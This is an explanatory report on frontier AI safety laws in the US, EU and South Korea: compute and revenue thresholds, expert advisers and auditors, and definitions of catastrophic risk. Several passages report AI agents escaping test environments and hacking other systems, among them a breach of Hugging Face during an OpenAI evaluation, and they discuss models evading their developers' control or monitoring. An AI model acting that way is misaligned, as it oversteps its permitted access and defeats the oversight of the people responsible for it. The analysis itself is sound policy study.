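# Frontier AI safety laws and the role of independent expert advisers

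## What frontier AI safety laws are and where experts enter them

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, because those models could contribute to deaths or damage on a very large scale. They apply to the model and the company that trained it, whereas most other AI laws deal with particular uses, such as hiring software or chatbots for children. Frontier laws are few and recent. California enacted the first American one in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act include comparable duties within much broader statutes. The US Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

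Under some of these laws, the developer judges how dangerous such a model is and publishes its reasoning. Others bring in outside experts, in roles that are easy to confuse with one another.

### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its developer trains it by feeding it text and other data and repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill on the subject, defines a weight as a numerical parameter, adjusted through training, that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without the developer's monitoring, so these laws treat stolen weights as a safety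 incident and not only as a commercial loss.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model's weights. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10^26 operations. With 10,000 chips each doing 10^15 operations a second, that would take about four months. The American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. Legislators use compute as a stand-in for capability because a developer can count it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

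### Statutes, executive orders and promises

A statute binds everyone it covers until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Under California's frontier law, SB 53, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that breaks the rules. A company does not break the law merely by dropping a voluntary commitment. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with President Donald Trump. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

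Voluntary commitments and laws overlap in safety frameworks, which are developers' own accounts of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Several developers wrote one before any law required it. American frontier laws now require large developers to publish and follow such a framework, so a company's own commitments become enforceable against it. Laws also shape voluntary commitments. On the day the Illinois House passed that state's bill, OpenAI released a voluntary governance framework built to match the California, New York and Illinois requirements, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

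An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the agencies they oversee. It can impose duties on companies only where a statute gives the executive that power, and the next office-holder can cancel it. President Joe Biden's 2023 order imposed certain obligations for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

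Trump's order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would make a 30-day review mandatory by law.

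Executive orders are also a weak tool against the states. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Displacing state law with federal law, or preemption, generally takes an act of Congress or power delegated by Congress. Crowell & Moring thought it unclear whether the order's plan for a federal reporting standard could survive in court without such authority.

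### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or injures many people or destroys property on the scale of a major natural disaster. Several American texts set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what its future could have held. An existential disaster would also count as a catastrophe, but nearly all catastrophes would be far less severe. For example, a chemical attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under the American laws but would not change humanity's long-term prospects.

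Much of the public alarm is about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that building it is comparable to Russian roulette. The state laws address a smaller risk. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is an exception among the federal proposals. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

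### Why legislators turn to outsiders

Regulators are at a disadvantage in judging what a frontier model can do, because the people who know most work for the company that built it. The company also holds the weights, internal test results and unreleased models. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The breach began during an OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model, according to press reports gathered in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Outsiders could have studied that model beforehand only if OpenAI had given them access.

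Governments employ few AI specialists. Merve Hickok, an AI policy researcher, told a House committee in March 2023 that the US government lacked the expertise to manage the changes under way. Governments can turn to AI companies for that expertise, as the Senate did that year in nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access while the public could not check what they told senators. They partly blame the secrecy for the failure of the bills that followed. Chuck Schumer, who organized the forums, blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Whichever explanation is right, the forums illustrate the problem with relying on companies for the information needed to regulate them.

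Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind a 2026 law on AI auditors, argued for involving outsiders by saying, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

### Advisers, auditors and officials

"Expert" can mean three different jobs in these laws, and the differences matter for what happens after the expert has found something worrying.

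Advisers may recommend a rule to the government or warn it about a model, but an official makes the decision. California's governor has twice convened a group of advisers. The EU has a standing scientific panel that can send formal warnings to the European Commission's AI Office.

Outside evaluators test a developer's model or judge whether the safeguards around it are good enough, while compliance auditors check whether the company followed its own framework. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028. Auditors depend on the developer for access and often for business, which creates a conflict of interest that a government's adviser need not have. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom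 touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

An expert employed by the regulator does the government's own technical work. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews. His bill would assign those reviews to the National Security Agency, and a developer could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. Expertise alone doesn't give an adviser or auditor that power. But civil servants answer to whoever runs the government, and an administration that dislikes their findings can reassign or ignore them.

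The FRONTIER Act would use all three. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules. Independent verification organizations, licensed by the under secretary, would assess whether the very largest developers manage catastrophic risk adequately. Expert panels, each focused on one or more specific risks, would advise the under secretary on granting and revoking those licenses, so they would assess the verification organizations and not the models directly.

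### From a veto to the laws of 2026

American frontier AI legislation began with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Among other things, it would have required developers of certain powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly and completely. Newsom objected that the bill applied stringent standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He also argued that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science", a phrase that the R Street Institute's *California’s AI contradiction* later used to criticize one of his own executive orders.

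Newsom then asked academics for the evidence. The office of the Governor of California (2025) released their study, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17, 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the shutdown duty and concentrated on disclosure through published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), three of the experts, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, credited the law with moving toward the "trust but verify" principles of their report. It is hard to say how much the report influenced the bill. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and would decide on this one too, so Wiener would probably have proposed a lighter version even without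 the report.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget package, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with SB 315, the first of the three state laws to require outside audits. Crowell & Moring described the three laws as in effect a national framework, since they apply to any major developer whose models people in those states can use.

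Federal drafting picked up at about the same time. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft over which as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction. The draft was split into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. That day, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems.

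California acted again on September 9, when Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state designate independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's bill creating a registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to have an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Nine days later, an executive order moved up deadlines under both laws and called for a second group of experts. The order could only ask for recommendations; it could not itself require companies to install a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

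The recommendations came on November 18 from the four advisers, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They proposed mandatory independent testing and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Newsom had vetoed an earlier shutdown proposal in 2024. This version, from his own panel, would let the state give the order. The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January.

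### Where things stand in December 2026

| Law or proposal | Status | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, applying in stages | In force August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025; Commission enforcement of those duties from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | In effect | Signed September 29, 2025; in effect January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed September 9, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
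| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, audit duty still to come | Signed July 6, 2026; annual audits from January 1, 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In effect | Passed December 2024; in effect January 22, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committee, under revision | Introduced July 23, 2026; outline of revised version November 19, 2026 |
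| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In House committee | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | In House committees | Introduced November 10, 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both houses | September 2026 |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune Senate bill | Talks stalled | Negotiations reported September 2026 |

LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the Senate talks in the last row began after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, and that people close to the talks called the bill the only realistic chance of AI safety legislation before the midterm elections. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by September 29 it was unclear whether the senators would even introduce a bill before the elections.

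The elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must start again. Lieu wants his kill switch bill passed before then. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. As of December 4, the Associated Press reported no consensus on preemption or on which core ideas could reach a final bill.

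Even with the new majorities, a federal frontier law in 2027 would need Republican votes in the Senate and, in all likelihood, the signature of a president who has encouraged the industry to police itself. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Senator Ted Cruz, who took part in the stalled talks, told reporters in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

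## Which developers and models the laws reach

Whether a frontier law covers a company depends on how much computation went into its models and, in the United States, also on how much money the company earns or spends. The laws set similar thresholds and differ mainly in how they combine them. These differences matter most for well-funded laboratories that sell little.

### The thresholds

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold and no financial test. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models at the time. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal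 Definition Should Too*.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's number of parameters (roughly, its weights), benchmark results and reach in the European market. The Act presumes high reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

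Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act originally had a floor of $100 million in compute costs and covered distilled models, which are smaller models that a developer trains to imitate a larger one. In March 2026 the legislature replaced both features with California's language, and Illinois then copied the same definition, according to Maldonado.

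The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds two financial tiers. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the preceding 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Spending counts whether the company books it as a current cost or an investment, and it includes security and evaluation as well as training. A company would have to check its status on the first day of every month.

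South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves its threshold for training compute to an enforcement decree, which sets it at 10^26 cumulative operations. The decree adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how widely it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These safety duties don't depend on the developer's revenue.

### From parameters to operations

Take a model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens. ("Active" matters because many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those enter the calculation.) At six operations per parameter per token, the first stage of training comes to:

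6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

The model's initial training took about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, nearly ten times the EU threshold and 4 percent below the American threshold of 10^26. The model will probably cross the American threshold too, because the American definitions also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. More than 4 × 10^24 operations of this later training would bring the total above 10^26.

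In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who then joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, cited industry estimates that this later stage took 10 to 20 percent of a model's total training compute, a share that many observers expected to grow. The model in the example ends up at about 1.07 × 10^26 operations if the share is 10 percent and 1.2 × 10^26 if it is 20 percent.

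Other choices about what compute to count can also determine whether a law covers a model. Suppose the developer first used a model of the same size to write six trillion tokens of artificial training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4.8 × 10^24 operations, enough by itself to cross the American line. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count this kind of compute, but the definition in the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise other questions, such as whether to count a training run that crashed and restarted from a checkpoint, whether to count an experimental technique that used a lot of compute and improved nothing, and what "training" would mean for a model that keeps learning after release.

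They say themselves that all of these questions can be answered. But states using the same compute threshold could answer them differently, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to choose the answer that keeps it below. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because most laboratories keep their training compute secret.

### A laboratory with $3 billion and almost no revenue

Suppose the company behind this model spends $3 billion a year on AI development and earns $5 million, because it is working toward a much more powerful system and sells almost nothing in the meantime. Its finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

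In the EU, the company has the full set of systemic-risk duties once it puts the model on the European market, despite its low revenue. In California, New York and Illinois, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so the heavier duties don't apply.

The FRONTIER Act gives the oddest result, because it would leave the company in the lowest tier. Over 36 months the company spends $9 billion, nine times the spending threshold for the first financial tier and close to the threshold for the second. But it takes in only $15 million, and a company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up. It therefore wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or get an outside audit, though a competitor with a ninth of its budget and a modest subscription business would have to do both.

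It is hard to see whom the revenue condition protects, since a small startup doesn't spend $1 billion in three years and the spending test alone would exclude it. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to meet both conditions, but Anthropic's proposal for federal legislation, published in June 2026, requires only one. It would cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue passed $500 million or its annual AI research budget passed $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The laboratory in the example would be covered.

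| Law or proposal | Compute | Money | The $3 billion laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, or Commission designation | None | Covered in full once the model is on the EU market |
| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue in the previous year | Lighter duties only |
| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Fails on revenue |
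| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Fails on both |
| South Korea | At least 10^26, plus conditions on capability and impact | None | Covered if it meets the other conditions |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Very large models | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending a year | Covered |

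Ownership can affect whether a law covers a developer. The American tests add up the finances of a developer and its affiliates, so a laboratory inside a big technology company counts its parent's revenue. The tests leave out investors that don't control the developer, even those that have put in billions.

### How well compute tracks danger

Compute was an attractive measure when developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones on more data. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators could track chips to see who was scaling up, and that "scaling laws", the statistical relationship between a model's inputs and its performance, gave a rough forecast of what the next model could do. The costs of regulation also fell on large companies that could afford them. Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending.

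The particular numbers never had much scientific basis. President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10^26 operations before any model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado, the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models above the threshold are especially likely to be catastrophic. They don't object to the threshold on those grounds, because the law often uses rough proxies, but they argue that this one is getting worse.

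Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming because it had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It also did better when given more time to reason, which uses compute after training and so doesn't count toward any of these thresholds. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

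Two years later, the problem extends to leading developers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute goes into Claude, and that much of the recent growth in capabilities came from better algorithms.

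Under the American texts, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one model above the compute threshold, but its duties cover only its frontier models, however large the company is. A stronger model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, so the duties don't apply to it. Likewise, the FRONTIER Act counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only when it involves a frontier model.

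California's law did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blamed sole reliance on the 10^26 threshold, IT之家 reported.

Fixed thresholds also age quickly. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a certain level of capability takes 10^26 operations today, then at that rate it takes:

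- after one year, 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations
- after two years, 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations
- after three years, 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 operations

The compute needed for the same capability falls below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months. The American threshold is already three years old. If the estimate is even roughly right, a developer in late 2026 could use less than a hundredth of the compute to match what 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2023.

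Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and more companies can afford big training runs, so more models exceed the threshold. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some of the most capable models while covering many that are no longer remarkable.

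As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary of commerce raise the compute and financial thresholds by regulation, but lowering them would take a new act of Congress. The bill also tells the under secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the best reason to lower the compute threshold. It would require a review only every two years, long enough for a 36-fold efficiency gain at Ho's rate, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction by delegated act, a kind of regulation that needs no new statute. California requires an annual reassessment, but the threshold remains in the statute.

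When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for the models of large developers. McCandlish expects this to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers whose systems are far from the frontier, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

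That objection would be serious against a compute test alone, but it is much weaker against Anthropic's version, which also requires $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The EconoTimes report puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the gap is often much smaller.

Legislators could instead define the models a law covers by their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories voluntarily adopt common limits based partly on this measure to pace development. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and explaining why loss alone makes a poor limit.

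OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a considerably lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, while o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, IT之家's account of Kaplan's article. Kaplan would rather combine benchmarks run after all training with other checks, including direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

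Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a definition based on capabilities. This is appealing because capabilities are what the laws are meant to address. But Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a good objection to using dangerous properties as the trigger. If finding such a property brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it, and governments currently learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies' own testing. A developer can't avoid knowing its compute bill, so compute is still useful as a first filter, provided that the threshold is low enough and another criterion excludes small companies.

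### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on the size of the company rather than on training compute. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could use spending on compute instead of all research spending.

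They see frontier AI as more like banking than like drugs. Regulators approve drugs individually because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. Similarly, a frontier AI company keeps altering its models after release and has to keep defending them against new attacks.

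Some risks come from a company's conduct or from several models working together, rather than from the properties of any one model. A company might fail to guard an algorithmic secret that lets a foreign government build powerful models, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures. A swarm of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even though each is far below the compute threshold.

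Company-based laws are also easier to administer. Model-based duties usually start with a "new" model, but developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update existing ones. Under a company-based law, nobody has to decide when an update becomes a new model. The developer could report at fixed intervals on any significant capabilities it has found, and also whenever it makes an especially risky decision.

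The most obvious way to avoid such a law is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected firms as one, including the common-control tests in banking law, and that so few companies are at the frontier that a sham division would be easy to spot. This depends on good drafting. The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled in that way, or shares such control. Read literally, this definition could exclude a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. That is presumably a drafting error, but it would matter in a test that adds up affiliates' money.

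Their spending test has a weakness that they discuss less. It counts only research aimed at models with broad abilities comparable to or beyond typical human cognition. A company such as Google would have to separate that research from its other AI work, and could argue over where each salary and data center belongs. Disputes about allocating costs would partly replace disputes about counting operations. Regulators and courts have much more experience with cost allocation, which is an advantage, but they would still have to decide which spending counts.

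A more serious problem is that a model can be cheap to develop and still be dangerous. Distillation and better algorithms let a company that spends far less than $1 billion build models that are somewhat behind the leaders'. If the leaders' models can help someone make a biological weapon, that company's models may be able to do so a year or two later. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the biggest companies would not be enough in that case, but they argue that it would still be necessary, because new dangers are likely to appear first at the frontier and governments need to learn about them there.

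The existing American laws already partly take this position. They use a model's compute and a company's revenue to decide who is covered, and many of the resulting duties concern how the company runs itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of mixed design a sensible intermediate step. Judging by the evidence since then, legislators could improve it considerably by replacing the revenue test with a spending test, or accepting either, and by extending the duties to all of a covered company's powerful models. The first change would cover the $3 billion laboratory, and the second would cover Kaplan's models below 10^26.

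### Internal use and the EU's research exemption

A company can run a powerful model for months before selling it, and may never sell it. The American texts largely cover that period. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a qualifying model, even if it never releases it. The FRONTIER Act applies to models "used" in commerce as well as those made available to customers, and requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally.

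Whether the AI Act covers a model depends more heavily on release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before that point.

These words became important after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*) that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argued that the law's research exemption covers such testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission nevertheless plans to open formal investigations as soon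 as December.

The companies' side has the plainer reading of Article 2(8). The article exempts testing before release, and an evaluation of an unreleased model is such testing, whatever goes wrong during it. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. That definition doesn't describe an accidental escape very well, even though an agent that breaks into another company's systems is acting in the real world.

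The Commission has two better arguments. First, Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and that duty would mean little if development were always exempt. Second, the Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of one life cycle. If the model that escaped came from the same pretraining run as a product already on sale in Europe, the Commission could therefore argue that it was already on the market. It would be much harder to apply the law to a model from an entirely new run.

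The exemption would leave a considerable gap, because a company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. It would cover that model during the months when outsiders know least about it.

### Modified, open-weight and foreign models

None of these laws exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the main safety duties. The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not for models with systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing an existing model's weights counts as a substantial modification if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This makes sense because the developer can't take the weights back.

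The laws mostly do not reach people who download and alter the model. Suppose a small company fine-tunes the example model, which was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and removes its safeguards. The altered model's total training compute still exceeds 10^26 operations, but the American laws define a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself used for training. The company used a tiny fraction of that amount, so it would probably not qualify as a frontier developer.

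Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute, here 4 × 10^25 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute, so the threshold is a poor sign of whether a modification has made the model more dangerous, though it is a reasonable sign that someone has built what amounts to a new model.

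As written, the laws cover foreign developers. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and generally requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. South Korea requires foreign companies above certain sizes, such as 1 trillion won in annual revenue or a million daily users in the country, to appoint a local representative. The FRONTIER Act would cover entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", and California's $500 million test isn't limited to revenue earned in California.

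The laws can be easier to enforce against a foreign company that sells subscriptions in the United States or Europe, because it has customers and income there to lose. A company that only posts model weights online may have no office, staff or bank account within a court's reach, and downloaded copies would keep working whatever the court ordered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models that are behind the frontier. Strict controls on possessing and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and would probably fail without close cooperation between governments. Ball and Ramakrishnan put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models to defend it.

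## Which harms the laws count as catastrophic

American frontier laws require a covered developer to look for dangers that meet the definition of "catastrophic risk" and let it ignore others. The definition also determines what a safety framework must address, which assessments the company must summarize publicly, and which employee warnings the law protects. The state laws regulate how a company manages such a risk but don't forbid it to create one.

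### The American definition, element by element

The definition comes from *California SB 53* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat it nearly word for word.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer's duties start before anyone suffers harm. The law doesn't specify how probable an outcome must be to count as material. In American securities law, courts weigh an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude. If they read SB 53 the same way, even a small chance of an enormous disaster would be material, but the text doesn't require that reading.

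For a harm to count, the model's development, storage, use or release by the developer must "materially contribute" to it, so the model can be one cause among several. If terrorists already have a laboratory and some training, a model that gets them past a step they couldn't manage alone has probably contributed materially.

The harm must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Deaths and serious injuries presumably count toward the same total. Property includes intangible things such as data, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. New York's original law set its threshold at 100 people, and the 2026 amendments lowered it to match California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

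All of the harm must arise from a single incident, a term the laws leave undefined. This requirement presumably excludes ordinary product harms, since any product with hundreds of millions of users could eventually be linked to a billion dollars in losses.

Finally, the incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
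- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

This is a closed list, and it leaves out most accidents. Suppose an engineer follows a model's bad advice about a dam, and the dam fails and kills 200 people. The model didn't help with a weapon, commit a crime or evade anyone's control, so the disaster falls outside the definition. The reference to murder is also a problem, because murder generally requires a guilty state of mind. If an unsupervised AI system killed 60 people through something closer to carelessness, a developer could argue that the human equivalent would be manslaughter, which isn't listed.

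The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government and from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

### How the FRONTIER Act differs

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives keeps this structure and these figures but changes the part on weapons. It adds cyber weapons to the list and replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available".

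The new test is broader in one respect, because it could cover help that falls short of expert level but that a beginner couldn't get elsewhere. For example, a model might patiently correct a beginner's mistakes without telling them anything that would impress an expert.

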